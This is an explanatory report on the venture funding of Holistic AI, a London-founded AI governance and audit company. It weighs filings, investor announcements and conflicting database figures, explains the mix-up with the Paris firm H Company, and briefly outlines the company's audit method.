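# Venture funding of Holistic AI, the AI governance and audit company

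## The company, and how a private investment becomes public

Holistic AI is a company that sells software and audits for checking AI systems against risk and the law. Adriano Koshiyama and Emre Kazim, two researchers at University College London (UCL), founded it in London in 2020. Several venture investors have confirmed that they put money in, but neither the company nor any of those investors appears to have published a total, and commercial databases contradict one another: one lists six investors, another no outside funding at all. (The Paris AI developer H Company, which used the name Holistic AI until May 2024, is a different business.)

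### Two founders and two legal entities

Koshiyama and Kazim met at UCL in 2018, according to *Emre Kazim*, a short profile on International Curators Forum's site. Kazim had trained in chemistry and philosophy and worked in UCL's computer science department, which, according to Holistic AI's *Emre Kazim*, was developing an interdisciplinary response to AI ethics. Koshiyama has a UCL doctorate in computer science and had spent time at Goldman Sachs's AI Labs and the Alan Turing Institute, according to Holistic AI's *Adriano Koshiyama*. They run the company as co-chief executives.

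The British company, Holistic AI Limited, was incorporated on 20 October 2020 and has its registered office at 18 Soho Square, London, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for HOLISTIC AI LIMITED (12962678)*. There is also an American company, Holistic AI Inc, which Holistic AI's *Privacy Policy* lists as the British company's parent. The policy is dated 21 September 2022, but the arrangement may be more recent, because a company can edit a web page without updating its date. The American company existed by 17 August 2023, when Holistic AI's *Privacy Policy* (2023) for a website named Polaris listed it as the operator, with Soho Square as its postal address. Three months later, Holistic AI's (2023) policy for another site, its Tracker, listed Holistic AI Limited as the operator.

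The public record does not seem to show when or how the American company came to own the British one. This matters for the funding history because venture investors normally buy shares in the parent company.

By 2024 the company was presenting itself as a California company. Holistic AI (2024) issued a press release on 27 March with a Palo Alto dateline, and its notice about joining a consortium of NIST, the American standards agency, gives the address 501 Forest Ave in the same city. A release from Holistic AI (2024) on 7 November is datelined San Jose, which need not mean the company had an office there. In 2026 Holistic AI lists two offices, at 95 Third Street in San Francisco and 20 Bedford Square in London.

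Holistic AI's main product is an AI governance platform, software that an organisation uses to list its AI systems, assess their risks and record compliance. OECD's *Holistic AI Governance, Risk and Compliance Platform*, a catalogue entry that the OECD does not vet, describes ratings for bias, efficacy, robustness, privacy and explainability, which feed a red-amber-green dashboard. The profile *Holistic AI*, from a market-research service, lists three more products: Safeguard, which puts guardrails around language models; Tracker, which follows AI legislation; and an audit service, which assesses clients' systems for bias, efficacy and compliance with particular regulations. Holistic AI markets these audits in a brochure as "third-party conformity assessment", meaning that the assessor neither built the system nor uses it. They are part of a wider trade called AI assurance, which involves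 testing, auditing and documenting AI systems so that others have grounds to trust claims about them.

### How a round works

A startup raises venture money by selling part of itself. Usually one investor, the lead, negotiates the price and terms with the founders, and others then join on much the same terms. The lead tends to invest the most and often asks for a board seat. In Britain, a company must notify Companies House when a director joins, so a board seat leaves its own public record. Companies House's *Filing history for CROWDCUBE LIMITED (07014587)*, the record of a crowdfunding firm, shows two such appointments in the first half of 2023. These entries give a name and a date but not whom the director represents. An investor with no seat, or with only a right to observe meetings, leaves no such entry.

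A seed round is an early sale of shares, or of rights to future shares, to outside investors. A Series A usually follows once the product has some customers, and is named after the class of preferred share that investors receive. No law defines either label. ToolJunction's database entry *Holistic AI* lists the company as "Seed" and names six investors but gives no amounts, so readers can infer almost nothing from the label about how much the company raised.

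Rounds also differ in what the investor receives. In a priced round the company issues shares at once. With a convertible instrument the investor pays now and receives shares later, generally at the next priced round and at a discount. The instrument may be a loan note, which is a debt until it converts, or a simple agreement for future equity (SAFE), which is not a debt. The British counterpart of the SAFE is the advance subscription agreement. Early rounds often use convertible instruments because they postpone agreeing on a valuation. They also delay the British filing that reports new shares, since the company issues none until the instrument converts.

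Official filings are the most reliable public source for the amount and date of a private investment, because companies are legally required to make them. Statements by the company or an investor come next, since both know the facts but choose which to publish. News reports rank below these statements because they are often based on them, and funding databases rank last because they compile the other three sources. Statements are a better source than filings for the identity of the investors, because filings rarely name them.

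### The British filings: SH01 and accounts

*Companies Act 2006, Section 555* (2018) requires a limited company to send the registrar a return and a statement of capital within one month of allotting shares. The return is form SH01. The current version, Companies House's *Return of allotment of shares* (2026), has fields for the number of new shares, the nominal value of each, and the amount paid on each, including any premium. Nominal value is a token figure the company sets for its shares, often a fraction of a penny, and the premium is everything an investor pays above it.

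Take an invented company whose founders hold 1,000,000 shares with a nominal value of £0.001. Investors buy 250,000 new shares at £8.00.

- Money raised: 250,000 × £8.00 = £2,000,000.
- Statement of capital afterwards: 1,250,000 × £0.001 = £1,250.
- Value of the whole company at that price: 1,250,000 × £8.00 = £10,000,000, or £8,000,000 before the new money.

The register's filing list shows only the second of these figures. It describes an SH01 as "Statement of capital following an allotment of shares", with the nominal total beneath, so a hurried reader could mistake £1,250 for the size of the round. To find the £2,000,000, someone has to open the document and multiply the number of shares allotted by the price paid for each.

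Even then, the product may not be cash. UK Development Holding Limited's *Return of Allotment of Shares* (2024) shows 12,652,349 new shares of £1 each and an "amount paid" of 12,652,349. The company raised no money from these shares because it was becoming the new holding company of a group and issued them in exchange for existing ones, according to the box for non-cash consideration. The current blank form has a field for the amount paid on each share, but this filing gives the total for all the shares, so multiplying it by the number of shares would give a false figure of about £160 trillion.

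Other allotments look like investment but aren't. Hannah Skingle, in *What Are Unannounced Fundraisings & What Can They Show?*, lists employees exercising share options, companies tidying up their share structure, and companies paying for services in shares. Convertible loans are investment, but the share filing can come long after the money. The compliance firm Commenda includes the conversion of loan notes among the events that require an SH01. Suppose someone had lent the invented company £500,000 a year before the round, with a right to convert at 20 per cent below the new price. The loan would become 78,125 shares at £6.40 each, and the SH01 would show £500,000 of shares issued now for cash received a year ago. If the lender had announced the loan when it was made, a database could easily count the money twice.

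The form also doesn't name the buyers. SeedLegals, a startup paperwork service, explains that individual shareholders appear only in the confirmation statement, which a company files at least once a year. Filings can also be late or wrong. Crowdcube's record has an SH01 of 30 January 2024 for an allotment made on 31 May 2023, and a second filing in July 2023 for an allotment of November 2021. A missing SH01 is therefore decent evidence that a British company issued no shares, but only after some months have passed.

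Annual accounts can serve as a cross-check. The balance sheet normally has a line for share premium, and the rise in that line from one year to the next is roughly what investors paid above nominal value. Unconverted loan notes are listed among the debts. However, the smallest companies may file a balance sheet that merges these lines, and accounts can be filed long after a share sale. On the Companies House timetable, Holistic AI Limited's accounts for the year to 31 October 2023 were due by 31 July 2024, so a share sale in November 2022 might not have appeared in them for twenty months.

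The SH01 returns most likely to show investors' money are those that the British company, Holistic AI Limited, filed between October 2020 and the arrival of its American parent, Holistic AI Inc. Later SH01s may record only the parent paying cash into its subsidiary. The first confirmation statement that lists Holistic AI Inc as a shareholder would help to date the change.

### The American filing: Form D

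Private American companies have no equivalent of the SH01, but many file a Form D with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, when they sell securities under the Regulation D exemption. The form is due within 15 days of the first sale. Innolope's *Kavia AI, Inc* describes one such filing, in which a San Francisco company unrelated to Holistic AI reported on 27 May 2026 that it had raised $2,000,000 of a $2,500,000 offering, and named two executives, one of them also a director. According to Equibles' *Airwa Inc*, the form also gives the minimum investment and the number of investors. It doesn't give a share price or list the investors, though an investor who sits on the board would be named as a director.

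Adding up Form D filings can overstate how much a company has raised, because an amended filing can include money already reported. *Hickory AI, Inc* lists a new filing for $12 million in October 2025 and an amended one for $27 million in March 2026, of which $15 million appears to be new. Adding the two figures would give $39 million and count the first $12 million twice. Both filings are for debt, and the only equity filing listed is for $82,904.

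A web search found no Form D from Holistic AI Inc., but this is weak evidence that the company sold no shares privately. It could have used an exemption that doesn't require the form, and some companies file late or never. If the British company sold shares before the American one became its parent, the sale would appear in British filings.

### Announcements, news reports and databases

No rule requires a private company to announce a funding round, and most in Britain do not. According to Beauhurst's *How to spot unannounced fundraisings* (2026), more than 60 per cent of deals are unannounced. These deals were worth £3.87 billion in 2024, and seed-stage companies accounted for about half of them. Beauhurst sells a database that finds such deals, so it has an interest in the number being large, and its own pages give shares ranging from "over 50%" to 70 per cent. Beauhurst also concludes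 in the article that most investment in private companies stays out of public view, which does not follow from a count of deals. Skingle's figures, also from Beauhurst, show that 65 per cent of deals in 2020 went unannounced but 73 per cent of the money was announced, so the unannounced rounds were smaller on average.

Most reasons for not announcing a funding round are mundane. Founders are busy, some investors prefer discretion, and a known investor's name can reveal a company's plans. Skingle adds that a company may want to hide a "down round", in which shares sell for less than in the previous round. An outsider therefore cannot infer from silence whether a round went well or badly, and silence is only weak evidence that the round was small.

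When the parties to a private investment announce it, they decide how much to disclose. AlbionVC's *UCL spinout Stanhope AI raises £2.3m*, about another AI company from the same university, gives the amount, the lead investor and the names of the other funds. Mozilla Ventures, the venture fund of the organisation behind the Firefox browser, confirmed its investment in Holistic AI in a comparable announcement in March 2024. The announcement is good evidence that the investment took place, but FinSMEs (2024), a news service for startup deals, reported three days later that the parties had not disclosed the amount. In funding records, "undisclosed amount" means a confirmed investment of this kind with no public figure. Any figure that appears later needs its own source.

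Most readers will find funding figures in databases, the better of which check company filings. More than 8,000 SH01s reach the British register every month, according to Beauhurst's *How We Source Investment Data & Calculate Valuations*, and the firm runs an algorithm over them before an analyst checks the ones it flags. But when a filing and an announcement give different amounts, Beauhurst gives priority to the announced figure, so an overstated amount in a press release can replace the one in the legal record.

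Other sources show no such method. GetLatka's *Holistic-AI* describes the company as "bootstrapped", with $0 of outside funding, which the Mozilla announcement alone disproves. It also lists a "disclosed" valuation of $24.1 million. That is almost exactly three times the $8 million it lists as 2025 revenue, so the valuation seems to have been calculated by formula rather than disclosed.

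## The investors and what is known of each investment

The best-documented investors in Holistic AI are Tola Capital, which had invested by the end of November 2023, and Mozilla Ventures, which announced its investment in March 2024. A Bloomberg interview supports a third, PremjiInvest. Databases name five others, most of them without support from any other source. None of the amounts invested appears to have been published.

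### The seed stage, around 2022

Startups often raise a seed round within a year or two of their founding, which for Holistic AI would mean about 2022. A web search found no announcement of such a round, and no filing or credible database entry giving an amount for it. Companies House, the British company register, may still hold an SH01, the form used to report newly issued shares. It also lists Holistic AI Limited's accounts to 31 October 2022 as filed, and a large share premium on that balance sheet would be a sign of an early share sale.

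ToolJunction's *Holistic AI* gives the label "Seed" without a date, so it could refer to a round in 2022 or to everything the company has raised since. Seedtable's *Holistic* lists a seed round of $220 million in May 2024, but for a developer of AI models that appears to be the Paris company. The size, date and investors of any seed round are therefore unknown.

### Tola Capital, by November 2023

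Tola Capital is a Seattle venture firm that invests in business software. Sheila Gulati, who had earlier launched Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, co-founded it in 2010. In late November 2023 Tola announced that it had closed its third fund at $230 million. *Tola Capital Closes $230 Million Fund III* (2023), a notice from Cooley, the law firm that advised on the fund, is dated 29 November.

GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported that week that Tola had already invested in Holistic AI from the new fund. Chowdhry (2023), in *Tola Capital*, listed Holistic AI among nine companies that the fund had backed by 30 November. Both articles seem to draw on the same announcement by Tola, so they are closer to one source than two, but Tola knows whether it invested.

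The end of November 2023 is only the latest possible date. A venture fund can usually start investing once its first backers have committed money, which may be a year or more before it stops accepting new ones.

Neither article gives the size of the investment. Tola meant the fund for 25 to 30 companies, so it is tempting to divide:

- $230 million ÷ 30 companies = $7.7 million each.
- $230 million ÷ 25 companies = $9.2 million each.

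This average is not an estimate of what Holistic AI received. Fund managers take fees, commonly about 2 per cent a year for ten years, which would come to $46 million here and leave $184 million to invest. Funds also hold money back to invest again in the companies that do well. If Tola kept half of the $184 million for later rounds, the first cheques would average between $3.1 million and $3.7 million. Tola has not published its fees or reserves, so these figures only illustrate how much fees and reserves could lower the average.

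The cheques also differ in size. According to Chowdhry, Tola planned to invest an average of $1 million to $4 million per company at seed stage and $5 million to $15 million at Series A or B. Gulati gave the same ranges in Pulse 2.0's interview *Tola Capital*. An average of $7.7 million to $9.2 million is about twice the top of the seed range or more, so it would be far too high if Holistic AI was a seed investment.

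If ToolJunction's label is right and applies to this deal, a cheque of $1 million to $4 million is the better guess, but still a weak one, because the ranges were plans for the whole fund and Tola had invested in Holistic AI before it announced them. Even the exact size of Tola's cheque would not establish the size of the round, since other investors may have joined it.

Gulati told Pulse 2.0 that Tola avoids companies building the underlying AI models and prefers "enterprise scaffolding", her term for the tools that businesses need around those models, such as those for responsible AI and AI security. Holistic AI fits that description. In *Tola Capital*, a profile for the American investment trade association NAIC, Gulati also stressed the importance of earning returns for the fund's own backers. Neither interview gives a specific reason for the investment in Holistic AI.

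### Mozilla Ventures, March 2024

Mozilla Ventures announced its investment in Holistic AI on 18 March 2024. Holistic AI posted the announcement on its own site under the same date, so both parties have confirmed the deal. The evidence for this investment is stronger than for any other in the company. The amount is undisclosed. FinSMEs (2024) reported that Holistic AI intended to spend the money on expanding its operations and on development.

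Mozilla Ventures, an impact fund that invests for a social purpose as well as for profit, launched in 2022 with an initial $35 million. It models its mission on Mozilla's earlier work on trustworthy AI. Its managing partner, Mohamed Nanabhay, attributed the investment to a shared vision of technology that is "transparent, safe, and responsible". Emre Kazim of Holistic AI said the collaboration would help the company keep growing. The announcement contains no information about Holistic AI's revenue or valuation, or about any test of its product.

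The size of Mozilla Ventures' fund, $35 million, loosely limits how much it could have invested. Mozilla Ventures named seven other companies in its portfolio at the time, and an equal split among the eight would be about $4.4 million each, before fees, reserves and later investments. Its investment in Holistic AI was probably no more than a few million dollars, though the fund may have raised more after its launch. Preqin's *Holistic AI Inc* lists a May 2024 round of the same amount, $35 million, from unspecified investors, but the Mozilla figure is the size of a fund, not of a deal.

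The database village.do dates the Mozilla investment 18 April 2024, exactly a month late. Anyone merging records from several databases could mistake this entry for a second investment.

Mozilla Ventures seems to have kept its stake. *At the India AI Impact Summit 2026*, the fund's account of what its portfolio companies did at that event, includes Holistic AI, whose Raj Bharat Patel spoke on a panel about AI assurance.

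It is unclear whether Tola and Mozilla Ventures invested in the same round. Their investments were announced at most a few months apart, and a company that raises money through convertible instruments can take it from one investor at a time. The two could just as well have invested a year apart and on different terms.

### PremjiInvest and the names in databases

PremjiInvest is a family office that manages more than $10 billion for Azim Premji, the founder of the Indian software company Wipro. NDTV carried an interview with its managing partner, TK Kurien, in which the reporter named Holistic AI, "an enterprise software business based in London", among the AI companies that PremjiInvest had backed. The location distinguishes it from the Paris company, which was still using the same name.

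Inc42's *Azim Premji's Fund To Boost Investments In AI Ventures* attributes the interview to Bloomberg. Gupta (2024), in *PremjiInvest to Bet an Additional USD 10B In AI Companies*, covered it on 29 April 2024, so PremjiInvest had invested by then. All three articles rely on the same interview, so they count as one source. In retelling the interview, Gupta misreported the $10 billion that PremjiInvest manages as new money for AI.

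The sentence about Holistic AI is in the reporter's words, not Kurien's. But the reporter had just interviewed him as the head of PremjiInvest, so the list probably came from the firm. A web search found no PremjiInvest portfolio page that would confirm or rule out the investment.

PremjiInvest started backing AI companies about three years before the interview, according to NDTV, so it probably invested in Holistic AI between about 2021 and April 2024. It could have joined a seed round in 2022 or invested alongside Tola or Mozilla Ventures. Kurien described the firm as "patient capital without an exit time frame", so it may be under less pressure to sell than an ordinary venture fund, which has to return money to its backers.

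There is weaker evidence that Dallas Venture Capital, a Texas firm that invests in American and Indian software companies, invested in Holistic AI. F4 Fund's investor directory page *Dallas Venture Capital* lists Holistic AI in the firm's portfolio. So does Dallas VC's *We collaborate with B2B SaaS Founders Who Are*, which seems to be an unofficial copy of the firm's home page and has an image captioned "DVC with Holistic Ai, Our Portfolio Company". If the firm wrote that caption, the firm itself has confirmed the investment. But the copy also repeats one case study three times and lists the firm's assets under management as $1 trillion, so it may be an unfinished draft.

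The directory and the copied page are probably not independent either. Both list 46 investments, 26 of them active, and $83 million invested, which suggests F4 Fund took its numbers from Dallas Venture Capital's website. The firm probably did invest, but this needs confirmation from the firm or Holistic AI.

F4 Fund's figures for cheque sizes do not help establish how much the firm invested. F4 Fund lists the firm's average cheque as $3.78 million at seed stage and about $56 million at Series C, but puts the top of the firm's usual range at $17 million. The averages are more likely to be the sizes of whole rounds in which the firm took part.

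The remaining investors are listed only in databases, without dates or amounts. EquityZen's *Holistic AI Stock (HOAI)* lists Kickstart Accelerator and Kemp Au Ventures along with three investors already discussed. (EquityZen runs a marketplace for shares in private companies, and "HOAI" is not a stock exchange ticker.) ToolJunction also lists Kickstart and adds Plug and Play Tech Center. F4 Fund lists Z5 Capital as another backer.

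Kickstart's appearance in two databases adds little evidence that it invested, since databases often copy from one another. A name's absence from a list is also weak evidence that the investor did not take part. EquityZen omits Tola from its list of "notable investors", even though the evidence for Tola is much better than for most of the names it includes.

| Investor | Date | Amount | Best source | Strength of evidence |
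|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown (seed round) | Perhaps about 2022 | None found | None found | No direct evidence of a separate round |
| Tola Capital | By 30 November 2023 | Undisclosed | GeekWire and Chowdhry, apparently from Tola's announcement | Good |
| Mozilla Ventures | Announced 18 March 2024 | Undisclosed | Mozilla Ventures and Holistic AI | Strong: both parties confirm it |
| PremjiInvest | By 29 April 2024 | None found | Bloomberg interview carried by NDTV | Fair |
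| Dallas Venture Capital | Unknown | None found | F4 Fund and a copy of the firm's home page | Fair to weak |
| Kickstart Accelerator | Unknown | None found | EquityZen and ToolJunction | Weak: databases only |
| Plug and Play | Unknown | None found | ToolJunction | Weak: one database |
| Kemp Au Ventures | Unknown | None found | EquityZen | Weak: one database |
| Z5 Capital | Unknown | None found | F4 Fund | Weak: one database |

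### Accelerators and corporate programmes

Some of the names in company profiles may not be investors. Accelerators offer startups a few months of mentoring and introductions to customers, and only some take shares in return, so Kickstart and Plug and Play could have worked with Holistic AI without ever owning part of it.

The company description on village.do describes Holistic AI as "backed by" Microsoft Founders' Hub and Nvidia Inception. Both are support programmes that give startups benefits such as cloud credits, technical help and discounts, and neither takes shares. *Holistic AI*, a profile in the magazine Technology Record, adds that the company belongs to Microsoft's Pegasus Program and sells through the Azure Marketplace, Microsoft's online shop for business software. These are sales arrangements, which may be worth more to Holistic AI than a small investment but are not evidence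 that Microsoft owns any of it.

Advisers' employers can also be mistaken for investors. In a brochure on Microsoft's website, Holistic AI lists advisers who worked at OpenAI, Google and Amazon. An adviser may receive some shares as payment, but would hold them personally, so the employer would not become an investor.

### After 2024: a new director but no announced round

A web search found no funding round that Holistic AI announced in 2025 or 2026. *What are the latest funding news in the AI governance market?* (2026), by New Market Pitch, a firm that sells market reports, includes eight rounds between 10 November 2025 and 10 April 2026, ranging from about $1 million for AI Score to $58 million for WitnessAI. None is Holistic AI's. This is only weak evidence that the company raised nothing, because many rounds go unannounced.

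Holistic AI (2026) announced that it had appointed Vahé Torossian to its board on 25 June 2026. Torossian spent 31 years at Microsoft, where his posts included president for Western Europe, and then worked at the software company Builder.ai. He is also a venture partner at Tola Capital. A venture partner is usually a part-time associate who brings industry experience and contacts, and is not one of the partners who run the firm.

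The appointment shows that Tola and Holistic AI were still connected more than two and a half years after the investment became public. It is consistent with Tola still being a shareholder, but Holistic AI did not mention a Tola stake or any new money in the release, and it did not describe Torossian as Tola's representative. Kazim instead emphasised Torossian's experience of selling business technology and building partnerships.

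Venture investors routinely sit on boards. In slides for a venture capital forum, SMU (2025), a Texas university, attributes 25 per cent of venture capital partners' activity to serving as directors and monitors. Torossian may therefore hold a seat that Tola has had since it invested, perhaps replacing someone else. Tola may instead have gained the seat by investing again, or Holistic AI may have met Torossian through Tola and wanted him as an independent director. The public evidence fits all three explanations.

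Even if a board seat belonged to Tola, that would not show how much of the company Tola owns. Directors need not own shares, and each normally has one vote, however large the stake of the investor who nominated them. On a board of five, the nominee of an investor with 8 per cent of the shares would have one vote, as would the nominee of an investor with 30 per cent.

It is also unclear which company's board he joined, because the release uses only the name Holistic AI. A Companies House record of the appointment would point to the British company, and his name on a later Form D would point to the American parent.

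## Why published totals run from $35 million to $300 million

Three commercial databases give different amounts for Holistic AI's funding. ZoomInfo's *How Much Did Holistic AI Raise?* lists $200 million from a single round on 8 May 2024. Preqin lists $35 million from the same month. *Revolutionizing AI Governance*, a page from SignalBase, which sells data to sales teams, lists $300 million without a date. None of the three lists an investor.

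The $200 million figure almost certainly belongs to H Company, the Paris developer formerly called Holistic AI. The $35 million figure could be real or another mix-up, and nothing supports the $300 million figure.

### The $200 million and the company in Paris

ZoomInfo's company profile, *Holistic AI*, clearly describes the governance company. It lists the Soho Square address, 11 to 50 employees and revenue below $5 million. A $200 million round would be more than 40 times that revenue, and more than three times the $58 million that WitnessAI raised in the largest of the recent AI governance rounds mentioned earlier. The figure is surprising but possible, since investors put even more into the Paris company when it had 25 staff, so the dates are better evidence than the size of the round.

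On 19 January 2024, Bloomberg reported that a team led by Laurent Sifre and Karl Tuyls was discussing raising more than €200 million for a planned Paris startup called Holistic (Bergen, Berthelot et al., *Google DeepMind Scientists in Talks to Leave and Form AI Startup*). Bloomberg noted that the startup was separate from Holistic AI, the London software business, and the news site PYMNTS repeated the distinction.

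The startup secured the financing in May 2024. Bloomberg's *DeepMind Alumni Raise $200 Million Funding Round for Holistic AI* (2024) reported it on 7 May under a headline that used the London company's exact name. The Next Web's *French AI scene toasts $200M for Holistic as Sonio sale shows risks* (2024) followed on 8 May, the date in ZoomInfo's record, and put the startup's valuation at $370 million. According to one of the sources for Sifted's *UiPath is investing $35m in French AI startup Holistic* (2024), the round consisted of $80 million of equity and $120 million of convertible bonds. This is consistent with a later Bloomberg report, republished by Advisor Perspectives, that investors had discussed providing roughly 40 per cent as equity.

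On 21 May the startup announced a larger total and a new name in H Company's *The “H” Company (hcompany.ai) secures $220M in seed funding* (2024). The $200 million and $220 million figures refer to the same round. PYMNTS's *Paris-Based Holistic Raises $200 Million to Develop AI Model* describes the earlier figure as the first instalment of an initial round. A database that added the two would count most of the money twice.

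H Company's round is much better documented than any amount attributed to Holistic AI. Two law firms that worked on the round have confirmed the $220 million. *The “H” company raises $220 million* (2024) is by Goodwin, which advised the company, and *Latham Advises FirstMark Capital on US$220 Million Seed Fundraising of H Company* (2024) is by Latham & Watkins, which advised an investor. Latham & Watkins also describes H as "formerly known as Holistic AI". Another investor, the automation software company UiPath, is listed on the New York Stock Exchange and therefore reported its share of the round in a filing to the American markets regulator.

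| | Holistic AI | H Company |
|---|---|---|
| Legal entity | Holistic AI Limited (British) and Holistic AI Inc (American) | H.ai SAS (French) |
| Founders | Adriano Koshiyama and Emre Kazim, from University College London | Charles Kantor, with Laurent Sifre, Karl Tuyls, Daan Wierstra and Julien Perolat, all four from DeepMind |
| Founded | London, 2020 | Paris, late 2023 |
| Product | Software and audits for checking AI systems | AI models and agents that carry out tasks |
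| Investors | Tola Capital, Mozilla Ventures and probably PremjiInvest | Accel, UiPath, Amazon, Bpifrance, Eric Schmidt, FirstMark and others |
| Funding in May 2024 | None confirmed | $220 million, announced on 21 May |

SiliconANGLE's *H, a new Paris-based AI startup, raises $220M from prominent investors* (2024) is the source for the French entity's name. The investor lists for Holistic AI and H share no names, although H's announcement does not name every participant.

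ZoomInfo does not explain where its figure came from, so the mix-up is an inference. But it is hard to believe that the figure is correct, because Holistic AI would have had to raise exactly the amount that newspapers were reporting for another company of the same name, within a day of those reports, without Holistic AI or any investor mentioning it.

### The same mistake in reverse

Seedtable also makes the reverse error, attaching Holistic AI's founding year to H Company. Its entry for a company named Holistic gives H's website, its Paris headquarters, its $220 million and two of its investors, Accel and Creandum, but lists the founding year as 2020, which fits only the London company. H's own announcement and Goodwin both put H's founding at the end of 2023, and Sifted put it in early 2024.

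A second Seedtable entry, for an "AI model development platform", repeats the wrong founding year. Seedtable also has a separate page for the London company, *Holistic AI*, which lists no funding. A database can therefore list both companies and assign the money correctly but still mix up other facts about them. An investor who checked only the name and founding year would think Holistic AI had raised the $220 million.

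A database that had merged the two companies could also add any H round after the 2024 one to Holistic AI's total. Fortune (2024) reported that in November 2024 H was already preparing to raise more money.

### The $35 million

Preqin's figure is harder to judge. Preqin attributes the round to Holistic AI Limited and describes the company's products accurately, but that is only weak evidence that the amount is right. ZoomInfo also describes the right company, yet it lists funding that almost certainly went to another one.

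The simplest explanation is that Holistic AI raised $35 million in May 2024 and did not announce it. The sum is within the range of recent rounds in AI governance, and many companies don't announce their rounds. But Holistic AI had publicised Mozilla Ventures' investment, probably a much smaller one, only two months earlier. It would be a little odd to announce that but not the $35 million, though a new investor might have asked for discretion.

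British filings could help settle the question. At the time, $35 million was worth roughly £28 million, so one or more SH01s from mid-2024 showing about that much cash paid for shares would strongly support the $35 million figure. Their absence would be weaker evidence against it, since the American parent may have sold the shares instead.

Preqin may instead have recorded another part of H Company's round. UiPath's *Form 8-K* (2024), a filing with the US securities regulator, reports that UiPath agreed on 3 May 2024 to invest about $35.2 million in the French company. Sifted's headline rounded this to $35 million and called the company "Holistic". The amount, month and name match Preqin's record. UiPath also described the deal as part of an "initial seed round", and Preqin lists Holistic AI at the "Angel & Seed" stage.

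The main objection to this explanation is that Preqin lists "unspecified investors", while UiPath's filing and Sifted's headline both name the investor. But ZoomInfo's record lists no investors either, even though Bloomberg's report of the $200 million named several, so databases evidently can omit names that were reported. If the explanation is right, ZoomInfo lists the whole Paris round, Preqin lists part of it, and neither figure is Holistic AI's.

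Someone may also have misread the Mozilla Ventures announcement. The only sum it mentions is the fund's initial $35 million, which a person or program could have mistaken for the size of the deal. This is conjecture, and it fits less well than the UiPath explanation because the announcement came out in March rather than May.

Confusion with UiPath's investment is the more likely of the two possible errors. But no one has published evidence of how the $35 million figure reached Preqin, and a real round would look much the same to outsiders. The figure is neither confirmed nor refuted, so it doesn't belong in a total as an established figure.

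### The $300 million

SignalBase attributes the $300 million round it reports to "prominent investment firms" but names none of them. The page has a button labeled "Unlock Investors", but no legal entity, share price or quotation from anyone involved. Most of the text describes Holistic AI's product in promotional terms.

Confusion with H, the Paris company, does not explain the $300 million figure, which is well above the $220 million that H announced. A round that large would also be hard to hide. H's smaller round produced a press release, notices from two law firms, a regulatory filing and reports in several publications, but a web search found nothing comparable for Holistic AI.

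Another SignalBase page, *UiPath Secures $22 Million in Funding*, announces a "latest funding round" in UiPath's voice, again without a date or investor. UiPath went public in 2021. A listed company can still raise money, but it would be strange for one to celebrate a $22 million round like a startup when it had invested more than that in H alone. SignalBase's claim about Holistic AI therefore deserves no weight without another source.

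### How a wrong figure spreads

The first error probably occurs when software or a hurried analyst finds "Holistic AI" in a headline and adds the funding round to a database record with that name. Bloomberg warned in January that there were two companies, but anyone who read only the headline in May would have missed the warning.

On its page about the $200 million, ZoomInfo uses a single entry to answer separate questions about the latest round, the largest round, the number of rounds and the total raised. It also suggests that the "recent major strategic investment" points to a plan to expand operations. Some of this text is evidently automatic, since ZoomInfo says in its company profile that Holistic AI has "very low activity levels" and then explains that this means the company is drawing "exceptional interest".

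Other sites repeat the result. AIX, a newsletter on business uses of AI, published a profile, *Holistic AI*, that correctly names Koshiyama, Kazim and Mozilla Ventures and then describes the company as "currently raising a $200 million funding round". None of the sources it lists appears to be about that round. A software vendor directory's page, *Holistic AI*, gives the company's funding as "Approximately $35M, May 2024" without mentioning that the investors are unknown. The market-research service behind another profile, *Holistic AI*, openly takes its funding data from Crunchbase. An article-writing program that searched the web would find several pages that appear to agree, even if they all came from one mistake.

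Reputable news outlets also publish errors. Bloomberg reported on 21 May that UiPath had invested $32.5 million, but the correct figure, given in the filing it cited, is $35.2 million. SiliconANGLE drew on Bloomberg's report and published the same wrong number that day.

### A test for funding claims

Five questions are enough to sort most claims about a private company's funding:

1. **Which legal entity received the money?** A brand name is not enough when two companies share it. A registered name, a website or the founders' names will usually separate them.
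2. **Who invested?** A named investor can confirm or deny the deal. "Prominent investment firms" cannot.
3. **When?** A date makes it possible to look for filings and to notice a similar deal by another company in the same week.
4. **Is there a filing?** For Holistic AI this means an SH01 in Britain or a Form D in the United States. An investor listed on a stock exchange may also have reported the deal.
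5. **Has the company or an investor confirmed it?** The confirmation has to cover the amount as well as the deal.

| Claim | Recipient | Named investor | Date | Filing found | Confirmed by a party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZoomInfo: $200 million | Holistic AI, but the details match H Company | No | 8 May 2024 | No | No |
| Preqin: $35 million | Holistic AI Limited | No | May 2024 | No | No |
| SignalBase: $300 million | Holistic AI, no legal entity given | No | No | No | No |
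| Mozilla Ventures: undisclosed amount | Holistic AI, no legal entity given | Yes | 18 March 2024 | No | Yes, but not the amount |
| H Company: $220 million | H.ai SAS | Yes | 21 May 2024 | Yes, for UiPath's $35.2 million | Yes, including the amount |

A claim does not have to pass every part of the test. Mozilla Ventures' investment is well established without a filing because both sides announced it. But the first question matters most, because a real investor, an exact date and a genuine filing are not evidence about Holistic AI if they belong to a different company.

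## What the money supports: Holistic AI as a third-party assessor

Holistic AI's investors have backed a company that became known for auditing other organisations' AI systems and now emphasises subscription software more. It was one of the busiest auditors under New York City's law on automated hiring tools. On its current page about that law, however, the company tells customers they may need someone else to sign off the audit.

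### How an assessment works

The founders and their colleagues set out their method in *Towards algorithm auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim et al., 2024), which divides the work into four stages: documentation, assessment, mitigation and assurance. The assessor first records what data the system uses, what it produces and how its developers chose the model.

The assessor then tests for five risks. The first is bias, the unfair treatment of individuals or groups. The second is poor efficacy, which means the system does its job badly, especially on new data. The third is a lack of robustness, which means the system fails when the data change or someone attacks it. The last two are leaks of private data and decisions that users and developers cannot understand.

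If a test finds a problem, the assessor recommends a fix, such as retraining the model on more representative data, and then tests the system again. A fix for one risk can worsen another. For example, reducing bias may make the system less accurate, so the client has to decide how much bias and how much error it will accept.

The last stage, assurance, is a declaration that the system meets a particular standard. According to a summary of *Towards algorithm auditing* on the OECD's website, the declaration covers only the law or standard used in the audit. A hiring tool could therefore pass a bias audit and still break privacy law.

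How much an assessor can find depends on its access to the system. In their paper, Koshiyama and colleagues define seven levels of access. At level 1, the assessor works from checklists without direct access to the system. At level 2, it can feed in invented cases and see the results. Level 4 adds the data used to build the system and the true outcomes, and at level 7 the assessor sees everything the developer sees. The paper recommends level 7 mainly for internal auditors and in-house consultants, because it means sharing trade secrets. An outside assessor is more independent but will often know less about the system.

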